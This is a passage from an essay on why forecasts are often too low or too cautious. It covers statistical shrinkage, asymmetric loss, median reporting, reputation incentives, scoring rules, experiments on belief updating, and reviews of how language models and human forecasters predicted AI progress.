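The reversal between one and two years is harder to explain. If the penalty and the noise stay the same, the formula gives the same slope at both horizons, because the predictable part of the error and the revision shrink by the same proportion. Frank and colleagues suggest that noise matters more at the longer horizon, but this is an additional assumption. Ridge regression produced the most extreme slope, but it forecast poorly, with about twice the analysts' mean squared error at two years. With fewer predictors, its two-year slope was only −0.190.

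Differences between companies fit the theory better. Frank and colleagues expected younger companies to have noisier signals and therefore lower slopes. The analysts' slope was 0.049 for younger companies and 0.139 for older ones, and ridge regression's slopes were −0.034 and 0.011, respectively. The lower slopes for younger companies also count against private noise as the only explanation, because the consensus slope for rational forecasters with private information is (1 − G)/G, and more noise lowers G and should raise the slope.

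Frank and colleagues also looked for a change among human analysts around 2013, shortly after scikit-learn, a free software library, made regularised methods easier to use. They classified 173 analysts as technically trained and 685 as not, based mainly on their degrees.

| Analysts | Slope before 2013 | Slope after 2013 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technically trained | 0.020 | −0.147 | 0.167 |
| Others | 0.107 | −0.014 | 0.121 |

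Frank and colleagues think the larger fall among technically trained analysts shows that these analysts replaced very cautious judgment with more moderate statistical penalties. But the two falls differ by only 0.046. If the four estimates were independent, that difference would have a standard error of about 0.1, so it could easily be due to chance. Nobody knows which analysts used machine learning, and the sample includes only people who were still publishing forecasts in 2018.

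The earnings forecasts were also too high on average, by $0.21 per share for the analysts and by $0.10 to $0.17 for the algorithms. Regularisation doesn't normally make forecasts too low on average, because forecasters usually leave the model's constant unpenalised. The forecasts then shrink toward the average outcome in past data, which may be well above the status quo.

### When a high forecast costs more

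Suppose a dealer has to order heat pumps before knowing how many customers will want one. Each unsold pump costs 300 dollars, and each missed sale costs 200 dollars, so ordering another pump is worthwhile only if the chance of selling it is above 60 per cent. If demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the dealer should order about 95 pumps. If the dealer then gives 95 as a forecast of demand, that forecast will be too low on average, even though 95 was the right number to order.

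Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, asked whether unequal costs of this kind could explain the errors of professional forecasters. In the version they tested, the cost of an error is

- α × error² for an underprediction, and
- (1 − α) × error² for an overprediction.

When α is 0.5, this is equivalent to ordinary squared error. When α is 0.4, an overprediction costs one and a half times as much as an underprediction of the same size. The forecast with the lowest expected cost then satisfies

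average error = (1 − 2α) × average absolute error,

where the absolute error is the size of the error regardless of its sign. With an α of 0.4, the average error should be one fifth of the average absolute error.

One can also infer α from a record of errors. In the original heat-pump example, the five errors were 1, 7, 3, −1 and 5. Their average is 3 and their average absolute size is 3.4, so α would have to be about 0.06. The penalty for overprediction would then be 16 times the penalty for underprediction. Few forecasters face such unequal penalties, so an unforeseen subsidy is a more plausible explanation.

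The standard efficiency tests can also give the wrong result when a forecaster minds errors in one direction more than errors in the other. Suppose a forecaster with an α of 0.4 has an average absolute error of 2 points in calm years and 5 points in turbulent ones. The forecasts will be too low by 0.4 points on average in calm years and by 1 point in turbulent years. An economist would find that turbulence predicts the errors and might conclude that the forecaster had ignored it. An irrational forecaster can also pass the tests, because a real failure to use information can cancel out the effect of minding one kind of error more.

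To avoid these mistakes, Elliott and colleagues estimated α and tested rationality together, using the method in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer, 2005). Suppose one calculates α separately for forecasts made after strong growth and after weak growth. If the forecaster used the growth figures properly, the two values should agree apart from chance. If the forecaster ignored them, no single α will fit both groups, and the test will reject rationality.

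Elliott and colleagues applied the test to 108 participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters who had forecast the growth of nominal output in at least 20 quarters. Ninety of the 108 were too low on average, and the mean shortfall was 0.6 percentage points at an annual rate. When the test assumed that forecasters consider predicting too high and too low equally bad, it rejected rationality at the 5 per cent level for between 19 and 56 forecasters, depending on which past information it used. When it allowed them to consider one error worse than the other, the number of rejections was generally close to what chance alone would produce, such as seven and five with two of the sets of information.

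Most estimates of α were between 0.3 and 0.5, so the loss from overprediction needed to be at most about 2.3 times the loss from underprediction, which is believable for many businesses. But each forecaster's record is short, and Elliott and colleagues warn that in samples of this size their test often cannot detect whether forecasters wasted information.

### Could any forecast be rational under some cost?

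If economists can choose any loss function after seeing the errors, they can make almost any bias look rational. Elliott and colleagues reply that they estimate only one number, α, and require it to fit several pieces of information at once. This rules out many such explanations, but a single α will still fit well if a forecaster is always too low by about the same fraction of the average absolute error, even if the real cause is an unduly pessimistic prior.

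Later work gives further reasons for caution. Wang and Lee (2014), in *Asymmetric loss in the Greenbook and the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, estimated the asymmetry over successive periods for this survey and for the Greenbook, the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts, and found that both its size and its direction changed. Anyone defending the forecasts would therefore have to explain why overprediction was the worse mistake in some periods and underprediction in others. Grolmusz (2023), in a thesis chapter written with Róbert Lieli and Maxwell Stinchcombe, examines what they call a serious identification problem in estimating α. Data on forecasts may not be enough to determine its value.

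Patton and Timmermann developed tests that work even when we don't know how much weight the forecaster gives to different errors. These tests instead require assumptions about how the outcomes behave, which are also uncertain.

Independent evidence of which errors forecasters most want to avoid would help more. Elliott and colleagues compared forecasters by affiliation, using the Livingston survey. Academics, who have little reason to fear one kind of error more than the other, had values of α closer to 0.5, which represents equal weight on both, than forecasters in industry and banking. At the 10 per cent level, the test that assumes equal weights rejected rationality for none of the six academics, one of the 12 industry forecasters and six of the 15 banking forecasters. The pattern fits unequal weights, but the groups are too small to establish this.

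### Means and medians

A forecaster can also predict below the mean by reporting the median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. This is the best forecast for someone who wants to minimise average absolute error instead of average squared error. Elliott and colleagues note that participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters aren't told whether to report a mean, a median or the single most likely value.

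The choice makes little difference when outcomes are roughly symmetric around their average, but it can matter a great deal when a few outcomes are extremely large. Suppose first-year sales of a new product have a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithm is normally distributed. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, then

mean = median × exp(σ² / 2).

In a lognormal distribution with a σ of 0.8, the mean is 1.38 times the median. If the median is 100,000 units, the mean is about 138,000, so a forecaster who correctly reports the median will be too low by about 38,000 units on average.

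These forecasts will also look timid, even though the forecaster has used all the information correctly. If σ is 0.8 for every product, the average outcome is 1.38 times the forecast at every forecast level, so regressing outcomes on forecasts gives a slope of 1.38. Regressing the log outcome on the log forecast gives a slope of 1 and no average error, but only if the outcomes are close to lognormal.

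A more general test is to count how many outcomes exceed the forecasts. For good median forecasts, the share should be about half, both overall and in any group identifiable in advance, such as the highest forecasts or those the forecaster had just raised. If 30 of 40 independent outcomes exceed the forecasts, the forecaster probably underestimated the median, because chance would produce at least that many only about once in 900 times. The evidence is weaker if a common shock affected many outcomes.

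Tests based on revisions can also mislead. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the government will approve a subsidy that raises heat-pump ownership by 50 points. Otherwise, ownership will stay the same. The median change is zero and the mean is 20. After the decision, the forecast will be either 0 or 50, so someone who reports the median should expect to revise it upward by 20 points on average, even though zero is the correct median today.

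The median defence must also fit the forecaster's stated uncertainty. With a σ of 0.8 and a median of 100,000, there is an 80 per cent chance that sales will be between about 36,000 and 279,000. A forecaster who was confident that sales would be between 90,000 and 110,000 cannot explain a 38 per cent shortfall by the difference between the mean and the median. The defence also fails for the inflation forecasts of the 1970s, because inflation exceeded them well over half the time.

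Writers sometimes confuse this kind of median with the median of a survey. If 40 people each forecast the mean of the outcome, the median of their answers is a consensus forecast of the mean and should be tested as one.

### Reputation and prizes

People who sell forecasts may care more about looking talented than about being accurate. *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?* (Ehrbeck and Waldmann, 1996) considers clients who judge forecasters before the outcome is known, by how their forecasts change over time. If talented forecasters see news early and seldom need large revisions, a less talented forecaster who receives important news late may revise only partway to avoid looking less talented. More generally, forecasters would compromise between reducing their errors and imitating talented forecasters.

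If forecasters bias their predictions strategically to look accurate, the bias should be in the direction typical of accurate forecasters. Ehrbeck and Waldmann found instead that the biases resembled the forecasts of people with large errors. They rejected their own models of strategic bias and considered the results more consistent with psychological explanations.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, studied clients who wait for the outcome and then try to infer how good the forecaster's information was. For example, a forecaster might have a prior of a 20-point rise for a town and a survey showing a rise of 40. If the right weight on the survey is 0.5, the honest forecast is 30. Clients who expect honesty will infer from the forecast of 30 that the survey showed 40.

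But the forecaster expects the outcome to be 30 and wants clients to think the survey was accurate, so the best strategy is to pretend that the survey read 30. An honest forecaster whose survey read 30 would say 25, so this forecaster also says 25. In general, the weight on the signal falls from k to k², which is 0.25 here. Forecaster C used the same rule, and regressing outcomes on its forecasts gives a slope of 2.

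Leaning forecasts toward the prior works only while clients take forecasts at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that once clients understand the incentive, forecasters can no longer convey all their information. Their forecasts become less precise but no longer lean toward the prior. Even when leaning works, it makes some forecasts too low and others too high, and these errors average zero if the prior is right.

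A contest has the opposite effect. If only the most accurate forecaster wins, someone who correctly predicts an unusual outcome has fewer rivals than someone who predicts near the prior. Forecasters then put too much weight on their own signals, so the slope of outcomes on forecasts is below 1. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies by Eric Zitzewitz and by Dan Bernhardt and colleagues that found this kind of exaggeration. Most of the slopes that Mincer and Zarnowitz estimated also fit this pattern, although they could have had other causes.

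*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines reputation and competition in one framework. In it, forecasters may predict too little change or too much, depending on which motive is stronger, so we can't infer the direction just from knowing that a forecaster has a career to protect.

Honest forecasts have a low forecast-on-outcome slope, so Ottaviani and Sørensen call it a misconception to treat a low slope as evidence of herding, which means copying other forecasters or staying close to a shared view. Close agreement among forecasters is also ambiguous evidence of herding. *Experts' earning forecasts* (Guedj and Bouchaud, 2018) found that stock analysts agreed with one another five to ten times more closely than with actual earnings, and attributed this to herding. But analysts who read the same company reports would agree closely without copying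 anyone, and they would all miss the same surprises. These analysts were also too optimistic on average, so whatever made them agree did not make them predict low.

### What scoring rules can fix

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has a 70 per cent chance can expect a score of 0.21 if they say so, and 0.25 if they say 50 per cent to seem cautious.

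For forecasts of a quantity, the choice of score also determines which number to report. Squared error rewards reporting the mean and absolute error rewards reporting the median, so survey organisers can remove this ambiguity by announcing the score in advance. Forecasters may also predict low because overpredicting would hurt them more than underpredicting. A score that penalises both equally removes this reason if they care only about the score, but not if their employer still punishes overprediction more heavily.

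Ranking people by their scores can bring back the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, and the one with the best Brier score wins a prize. If everyone says 70 per cent, each gets a tenth of the prize. If one person says 75 per cent instead, that person has a 70 per cent chance of winning the whole prize. Paying each person according to their own score removes this incentive.

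Scoring rules don't give forecasters better information or correct mistaken priors. If a forecaster believes that a trend is about to end, a proper scoring rule encourages them to say so, even if they are wrong.

### Telling the explanations apart

The table shows the pattern that each explanation predicts for a forecaster whose prior is otherwise right.

| Explanation | Average error | Outcome-on-forecast slope | Distinctive evidence |
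|---|---|---|---|
| Too strong a statistical penalty | About zero | Above 1 | Weakening the penalty improves accuracy on new data |
| Overprediction costs more | Positive | 1 if uncertainty is the same for every forecast | The shortfall grows with uncertainty and disappears when the costs are equal |
| Median of an outcome with a long upper tail | Positive | Above 1 if uncertainty grows in proportion to the forecast | About half of outcomes exceed the forecasts |
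| Reputation among clients who expect honesty | About zero | Above 1 | The caution disappears when forecasts are anonymous |
| Prize for the most accurate forecaster | About zero | Below 1 | The exaggeration disappears when each person's pay depends only on their own score |

If forecasts are too low on average, a useful first check is the share of outcomes that exceeded them. A share near one half supports the explanation that forecasters report medians. With an α of 0.4 and normally distributed errors, about 56 per cent of outcomes would exceed the forecasts, so distinguishing asymmetric loss from median reporting by this share alone would require several hundred independent forecasts.

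A pessimistic prior is harder to distinguish from asymmetric loss, where overpredicting is worse for the forecaster than underpredicting, because both lead to larger shortfalls when the evidence is poor. The best way to separate them is to ask forecasters for a whole probability distribution, which the Survey of Professional Forecasters collected alongside single forecasts in its early years. If someone predicts low because of asymmetric loss or because they report medians, the mean of their distribution will be higher than the single number they publish. If the mean is also repeatedly too low, the shortfall comes from what the forecaster believes, or at least claims to believe.

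## What evidence is there that people revise their beliefs too little?

Nobody knows exactly what professional forecasters had seen or believed before they made their forecasts, so anyone can defend a low forecast by suggesting a prior that would justify it. This is much less of a problem in laboratory experiments, where psychologists tell people the prior and the strength of the evidence, calculate the right answer with Bayes' theorem, and compare it with the answers people give.

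### Chips drawn from a bag

The psychologist Ward Edwards and his colleagues at the University of Michigan used a task with bags of poker chips. *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965) describes a version in which a bag contains either 70 red chips and 30 blue ones or the reverse. The experimenter shows a student one chip at a time, as if drawing it from the bag and putting it back. After each chip, the student estimates how likely the bag is to be mostly red.

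Each red chip multiplies the odds on the mostly red bag by 70/30, or about 2.33, and each blue chip divides them by the same number. Therefore

odds = prior odds × (70/30)^(red chips − blue chips).

Suppose the two kinds of bag are equally likely at the start, and the first 12 draws produce 8 red chips and 4 blue ones. The odds that the bag is the mostly red kind are then 2.33⁴, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 97 per cent.

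The students' answers roughly followed the same formula, but as if they had raised 70/30 to a power k. The correct k is 1. In an experiment with 15 students, k ranged from 0.15 to 0.76. The five who reported probabilities had an average k of 0.22, which gives an answer of 68 per cent instead of 97. When the right answer was above 99.9 per cent, students typically said between 80 and 90.

People may dislike going near the end of the probability scale, but this explains only a small part of the shortfall. Edwards and a colleague tested it by having five of the students state odds, which have no upper limit, and another five set a pointer on a logarithmic scale of odds. The majority colour made up 70 per cent of the chips. Students who reported probabilities behaved as if it made up 55 per cent, and the two odds groups behaved as if it made up 56 and 57 per cent.

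The students may have started from a different prior. One piece of evidence can't rule this out because, as *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* points out, a weak response to evidence looks the same as a strong prior. A series of draws can separate the two. A mistaken prior offsets the log odds by the same amount after every draw, while a low k shrinks every change in them.

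The students may have doubted what the experimenter told them about the bags, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Someone who suspected a 55–45 mixture would have given much the same answers. But Edwards mentions an unpublished study in which people chose their own figures for how likely the evidence was under each hypothesis, and their conclusions were still too cautious.

Psychologists use the term conservatism for the tendency to revise beliefs too little. In *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, Phillips and Edwards (1966) found that this bias did not depend on the prior or the amount of data, but decreased as each piece of evidence became weaker. People learned more when they were paid for accuracy, but payment did not remove the bias in the early experiments.

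### Weak and strong evidence

Edwards had already found an exception. When the evidence was almost worthless, people's estimates were usually more extreme than Bayes' theorem justified.

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) examined this exception with a much wider range of evidence. They showed 500 people a card from one of two decks, a green one with more spades than diamonds or a purple one with more diamonds than spades, and asked them to estimate the probability that it came from each deck. People responded too little to seeing a spade when spades made up well over 60 per cent of the green deck, and too much when the share was below 60 per cent. They treated very weak evidence as if it were twice as strong, so a card that justified moving from 50 to 51 per cent would move them to about 52.

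Earlier researchers had rarely tested such weak evidence. Augenblick and colleagues cite a survey by the economist Daniel Benjamin that found underreaction to be far more common than overreaction. But in the surveyed papers that gave people a single signal of this kind, the signal was always at least 60 per cent reliable. This choice of evidence helps to explain why underreaction seemed so general.

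Augenblick and colleagues propose that people know which way the evidence points but are unsure how strong it is, so they shrink their rough estimate of its strength toward a moderate value. This makes weak evidence seem too strong and strong evidence too weak. The effect was larger among people with less experience of the task, as the theory predicts.

The same pattern appeared outside card games. Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning after various events in a game. The fans reacted too much to a basket in the first quarter, when it is weak evidence of who will win, and too little to one in the fourth. For betting and financial markets, where nobody knows the right probability, the researchers compared how much beliefs moved with how much uncertainty fell. The beliefs implied by prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American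 companies, moved too much when the outcome was months away, and by the right amount or too little in the last two weeks.

### When the world may have changed

In the bag task, the truth stays the same while evidence accumulates. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) studied a problem closer to forecasting a trend that may have changed. A computer starts drawing balls from a mostly red bin. Before each draw, it has a fixed chance of switching permanently to a mostly blue bin. After each ball, people estimate the probability that the computer has switched.

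The right answer depends on how often switches occur and how informative each ball is. Massey and Wu told 40 participants both numbers and varied them from round to round. They then estimated which numbers would best explain the participants' answers, assuming the participants otherwise applied Bayes' theorem correctly. The table converts these estimates into the units of the task.

| What people were told | True value | Value implied by their answers |
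|---|---|---|
| Chance of a switch before each draw | 2% | 3.4% |
| | 5% | 5.8% |
| | 10% | 7.1% |
| | 20% | 10% |
| How many times likelier a blue ball is after the switch | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| | 3 | 2.8 |
| | 9 | 5.6 |

People responded to the differences between environments, but not nearly enough. Massey and Wu call this system neglect, because people focus on the latest signals and neglect the system that produced them.

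Suppose the first ball is blue. If switches are frequent (20 per cent) and the balls are informative (blue is 9 times as likely after a switch as before), the probability of a switch is 69 per cent, but the implied values give only 38 per cent. If switches are rare (2 per cent) and the balls are uninformative (blue is 1.5 times as likely after a switch), the correct probability is 3 per cent, but the implied values give about 7 per cent.

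The participants' revisions were generally too small. After a blue ball in the first environment, people typically revised their answer by 12 percentage points when they should have revised it by 23, given their previous answer. Even in the second environment, they typically moved by 2 points instead of 6. Overreaction was much clearer when Massey and Wu asked 50 other students to predict the colour of the next ball. These students changed their predictions 42 per cent more often than they should have. When switches were rare and the balls uninformative, they first predicted blue when the chance of a switch was only 11 per cent on average, but they waited until it was 90 per cent when switches were frequent and the balls informative.

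Whether people react too little overall therefore depends partly on how they have to answer. The difference in how people react between environments is more dependable. *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* also finds that people neglect how often changes occur and how informative the evidence is.

Massey and Wu's results are relevant to series that accelerate repeatedly and can be measured precisely. A forecaster who treats them like slower, noisier series will mistake a real acceleration for a temporary one and wait too long for confirmation. But a quantity that has grown by 50 per cent a year for decades is stable in Massey and Wu's sense, because its growth rate has not changed. If the yearly figures are also noisy, the results suggest that people will be too quick to announce a new trend.

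### From bags to forecasts

A person guessing which bag the chips came from is inferring a hidden state, while a forecaster usually has to predict a future value. After a good earnings report, for example, judging how likely it is that the company is well run is the first kind of task, and predicting next year's earnings is the second.

In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2024) asked people to infer a hidden state and to forecast future outcomes in the same experimental setting. Participants revised their inferences too little and their forecasts too much. Evidence that students revise too little in poker-chip experiments therefore doesn't by itself show that professional forecasters do the same.

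The evidence from surveys of professionals is also mixed. In *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, Bastianello and Imas (2025) summarise it as mostly overreaction, with more underreaction at short horizons and for quantities whose changes last. The work on individual economic forecasters described earlier also found overreaction for most quantities, but not for unemployment. The experiments give reason to suspect that forecasters revise too slowly when changes last and the evidence is strong, but a forecaster's own record is a better test.

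### Exponential growth

Some people forecast too low because they extrapolate badly, even if they take in every new figure immediately. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria (1975) asked people to continue series that grew by a constant factor. People underestimated the later values, and it was not unusual for two thirds of them to give less than a tenth of the right answer.

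In the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, each number is about 2.7 times the previous one, so the value five steps after 148 is about 22,000. The kind of answer Wagenaar and Sagaria often received would be below 2,200. Adding the latest increase of 93 five times gives only 613.

In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman (2009) later found that people who more strongly underestimated compound growth borrowed more and saved less. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the misperception caused the borrowing.

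Exponential growth bias would make forecasts too low on average for any quantity that keeps growing exponentially. Conservatism alone doesn't have this effect, because it shrinks upward and downward revisions alike. But professionals can avoid the bias by calculating growth on a spreadsheet, and a forecast below the exponential curve may reflect a belief that growth will slow. To show the bias, researchers would have to ask forecasters what growth rate they expect and check whether their forecasts follow from it.

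### People who doubt their own reasoning

People can know all the facts and still be unsure they reasoned correctly from them. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) measured this doubt in online experiments with more than 3,000 participants.

In one experiment, 500 people saw one, three or five coloured balls drawn from one of two bags and estimated the probability that they came from a particular bag. The prior probability of that bag ranged from 1 to 99 per cent, and the majority colour made up 65, 75 or 90 per cent of a bag's balls. More accurate estimates gave people a better chance of winning 10 dollars. They then said how certain they were that their estimate was within one percentage point of the best possible answer.

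People had some doubt in more than 90 per cent of these problems. The more they doubted an answer, the closer it tended to be to 50 per cent. People in the least doubtful quarter responded most to the true probabilities, and the response weakened with each more doubtful quarter. The same people tended to be doubtful throughout, and their doubt had a correlation of about 0.7 between repeated decisions of the same kind. In a related experiment on lotteries, the usual distortion of probabilities almost disappeared when people reported no doubt.

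Enke and Graeber also made some problems harder by replacing the numbers with algebraic expressions. This increased people's doubt and pulled their answers further toward the middle. A fixed dislike of strong conclusions would not explain why harder arithmetic moved the answers. But doubt may be only a symptom of difficulty, and Enke and Graeber leave open whether it causes cautious answers.

Enke and Graeber describe the average answer with the formula

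answer = λ × right answer + (1 − λ) × default,

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and falls as people's thinking becomes noisier. In their experiments, the default is a middling answer such as 50 per cent. In a separate article, Enke and Graeber, in *Cognitive uncertainty*, give the example of Barack Obama in April 2011. Intelligence officers told him that the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a certain compound was between 30 and 95 per cent, and he replied that it was "50:50".

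With a λ of 0.6 and a default of 50 per cent, people would underpredict an event with a true probability of 90 per cent, giving it 74 per cent, and overpredict one with a true probability of 10 per cent, giving it 26 per cent. This kind of caution therefore makes forecasts too low on average only if most of the questions concern likely events. It also raises the probability that people give to a change they think unlikely, so it isn't a preference for the status quo.

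Enke and Graeber also asked participants how likely an investment in the S&P 500 was to be worth less than a given amount after a year. Participants who were less sure of their answers again gave answers closer to 50 per cent. This suggests that the pattern extends beyond artificial problems, but the researchers had to judge these answers against historical frequencies and did not know what information each participant had.

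### Mistakes that only look like caution

Random mistakes can make people's average answer look conservative even when nobody is cautious. When the correct probability is near 100 per cent, an answer has more room to be too low than too high, so random mistakes pull the average toward the middle. The psychologists Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence*, showed that random error could make the same people look both too cautious and too confident. Which mistake we see can depend on whether we regress people's answers on the correct probabilities or the correct probabilities on people's answers.

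Guessing can have the same effect. If people work out the right answer four times out of five and otherwise pick a number at random from 0 to 100, their average answer to a problem whose right answer is 95 will be 86. As Enke and Graeber note, this kind of guessing gives the same formula for the average as a deliberate pull toward a default. But the median would still be 95, so it helps to look at the whole distribution of answers.

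Massey and Wu designed an experiment to test whether random error could explain their results. They chose sequences of balls so that the correct probability of a switch was nearly the same in very different environments. For example, three red balls followed by three blue ones gave a 41 per cent chance of a switch when switches were rare and the balls uninformative. The sequence red, red, blue, red, blue, red gave almost the same chance when switches were three times as common and the balls much more informative. If people's errors were only random, they should look similar in both cases.

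In Massey and Wu's experiment, people were most inclined to overestimate the chance of a switch when switches were rare and the balls uninformative, and to underestimate it when switches were common and the balls informative. Of the 32 participants, 29 followed this predicted pattern in most of the comparisons. Random error probably contributed, as Massey and Wu accept, but it can't be the whole cause.

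### Can too little revision be rational?

Several economists, including Michael Woodford, regard compressed answers as a sensible response to noisy thinking. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), whose model Enke and Graeber build on, assume that people perceive probabilities imprecisely and combine what they perceive with a prior. The same shrinkage formula applies, with mental noise in place of noise in the data.

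Suppose a person's mental arithmetic is right on average, but its errors vary as much as the right answers do. Their best estimate is then halfway between their calculation and the average right answer. If the right answers average 50 per cent and their calculation gives 90, they should say 70. Someone who finds the problem harder should answer even closer to 50. This fits the finding that people who doubt their reasoning give more moderate answers.

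We can check whether people shrink by the right amount. If they shrink efficiently, the slope from regressing their answers on the correct answers equals the squared correlation between the two. Four of the five students who reported probabilities to Edwards had correlations of about 0.8 or more between their log odds and the evidence. Their slopes should therefore have been at least about 0.64, but they were between 0.15 and 0.31. Their answers were too consistent for random noise in each calculation to justify shrinking this much.

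If students remained unsure how much a chip proves, that could explain why their guesses were both consistent and cautious. A student might settle on a low figure at the start and use it throughout, as in the theory that Augenblick and colleagues propose. But if the doubt only made students' guesses inaccurate, some of them should have guessed too high. All 15 were too low, so anyone defending the students as rational must also assume that everyday experience had taught them to expect weaker evidence. That assumption is another convenient prior, this time about evidence in general, and the experiments were meant to exclude convenient priors. The defence would be more convincing if people adjusted after long practice with strong evidence. In Massey and Wu's first experiment, system neglect weakened somewhat after the early rounds but then persisted.

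Part of the dispute is about the word "rational". A person who does the best they can with unreliable mental arithmetic is rational in Woodford's sense, but does not have rational expectations. Their forecasts can pass the test that regresses outcomes on forecasts, but they fail the wider test of efficiency, because anyone with a calculator and the same information could predict their errors. For people who use the forecasts, failing the efficiency test is the important problem, whether or not we call the forecaster rational.

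The rest of the dispute is empirical. If noisy thinking causes the caution, then calculators, clearer presentation and practice should reduce it. People's default answer should also shift when they learn that the right answers are usually high or usually low. A fixed reluctance to change one's mind would be much less affected by any of these.

### Language models that date advances too late

Forecasts by AI language models have a similar tendency. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a set of questions from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. They asked six models when certain advances would become public, and tested each model on advances that came after its training data ended.

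| Model | End of training data | Median delay in predicted date | Mean delay in predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 26 months | 35.9 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 13 months | 12.6 months |
| GPT-OSS | June 2024 | 12 months | 25.6 months |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 10 months | 15.7 months |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 6.5 months | 9.5 months |
| LLaMA 3.3 | December 2023 | 4 months | 4.9 months |

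All six models predicted dates that were too late on average. But when Wu and colleagues asked whether a given result would be achieved by a certain date, GPT-5.4 and LLaMA 3.3 leaned toward "yes", while most of the others leaned toward "no". The predictions also clustered on a few dates, which suggests that the models often defaulted to round dates instead of estimating the timing of each advance.

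The questions cover only advances that had happened by March 2026, which would make even good forecasts look late. Suppose each advance is equally likely to come in any of the next 60 months, so the correct median forecast is 30 months. The advances that come in the first 12 months have a median of about 6 months, so a researcher who includes only those would see perfect forecasts as about 24 months too late. The advances that would balance this error haven't happened yet, so they are not in the data.

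Wu and colleagues also asked some questions before anyone knew the answers. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI systems operate computers, was 79.6 per cent, and the models had to predict when it would reach 83 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.4 per cent in May, earlier than any of them had predicted. But this is only one question, and the first questions to resolve will tend to be ones where progress was unexpectedly fast.

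The models did somewhat better when Wu and colleagues let them search the web, first only for material from before the end of their training data and then without restriction. GPT-5.4's score for dates improved much more in the second step than in the first. An unrestricted search could find the publication date, so this difference doesn't show that the model had failed to use the older material. When people and GPT-4o received the same older evidence about 100 advances in AI, people predicted the dates more accurately, scoring 0.65 against 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The scores do not show whether the people's dates were also too late, and some participants may have remembered the events despite instructions to skip any they recognised.

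The models' late dates might come from cautious predictions in their training text, from a poor sense of how quickly research moves, or largely from the choice of questions. The models gave only one date for each advance, so the results are evidence of their average error but don't show whether they revise too slowly. To test that, researchers would have to ask a model for the date repeatedly as news arrives, and include advances that never happen.

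## How far have forecasts of AI progress fallen short?

Since 2021, forecasts of AI test scores and AI company revenue have usually been too low, sometimes by a wide margin. Other forecasts were accurate, and a few were too high. The easiest forecasts to check are those about benchmarks, which are sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. They are easy to check because each benchmark produces a score, so we can compare the forecast with the outcome and with the status quo, which is the best score on the day of the forecast.

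Where all three numbers exist, we can calculate

share of the change predicted = (forecast − status quo) / (outcome − status quo).

A share of 1 means the forecaster predicted the whole change. In the heat-pump example, ownership in town E rose by 15 points and the forecaster predicted a rise of 10, a share of 0.67. The share describes a single forecast, so it isn't a regression slope and can't distinguish forecasts that are too low on average from forecasts that are compressed. It also becomes erratic when the actual change is small.

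### Steinhardt's contests

*AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) follows up forecasts that Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned in August 2021 through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two test whether systems can recognise actions in videos and classify images altered to mislead them. The table gives the first year's results in per cent.

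| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3 | 37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1 | 67.5 | 10.4 |
| Video recognition | 73.0 | 75.3 | 2.3 |
| Altered images | 70.4 | 66.6 | −3.8 |

The results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90 per cent intervals, the ranges that should contain the outcome nine times out of ten.

A single result produced the large error on MATH. The best score in August 2021 was 6.9 per cent. The forecasters predicted a rise of 5.8 points, only 0.13 of the actual rise of 43.4 points. Google published the score of 50.3 per cent, for its Minerva model, on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, when the best score was still about 7 per cent, the same forecast would have been almost 6 points too high.

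The timing doesn't explain every error. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, to predict the MATH score for 2026. The group gave about a one in four chance that the score would exceed 50.3 per cent by then, and Minerva reached that level four years early.

The contest's forecasts for later years were also much too low. The 2025 outcome in the next table comes from a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), which closed at the start of 2025.

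| Date | MATH forecast made in August 2021 | Outcome | Share of the change predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7 | 50.3 | 0.13 |
| June 2023 | 21 | 69.6 | 0.22 |
| June 2025 | 52 | at least 94.8 | at most 0.51 |

In 2021, Steinhardt found the forecast of 52 per cent surprisingly bold. The predicted share improved at longer horizons partly because scores can't exceed 100 per cent, which left the actual score little room to rise further above the forecast.

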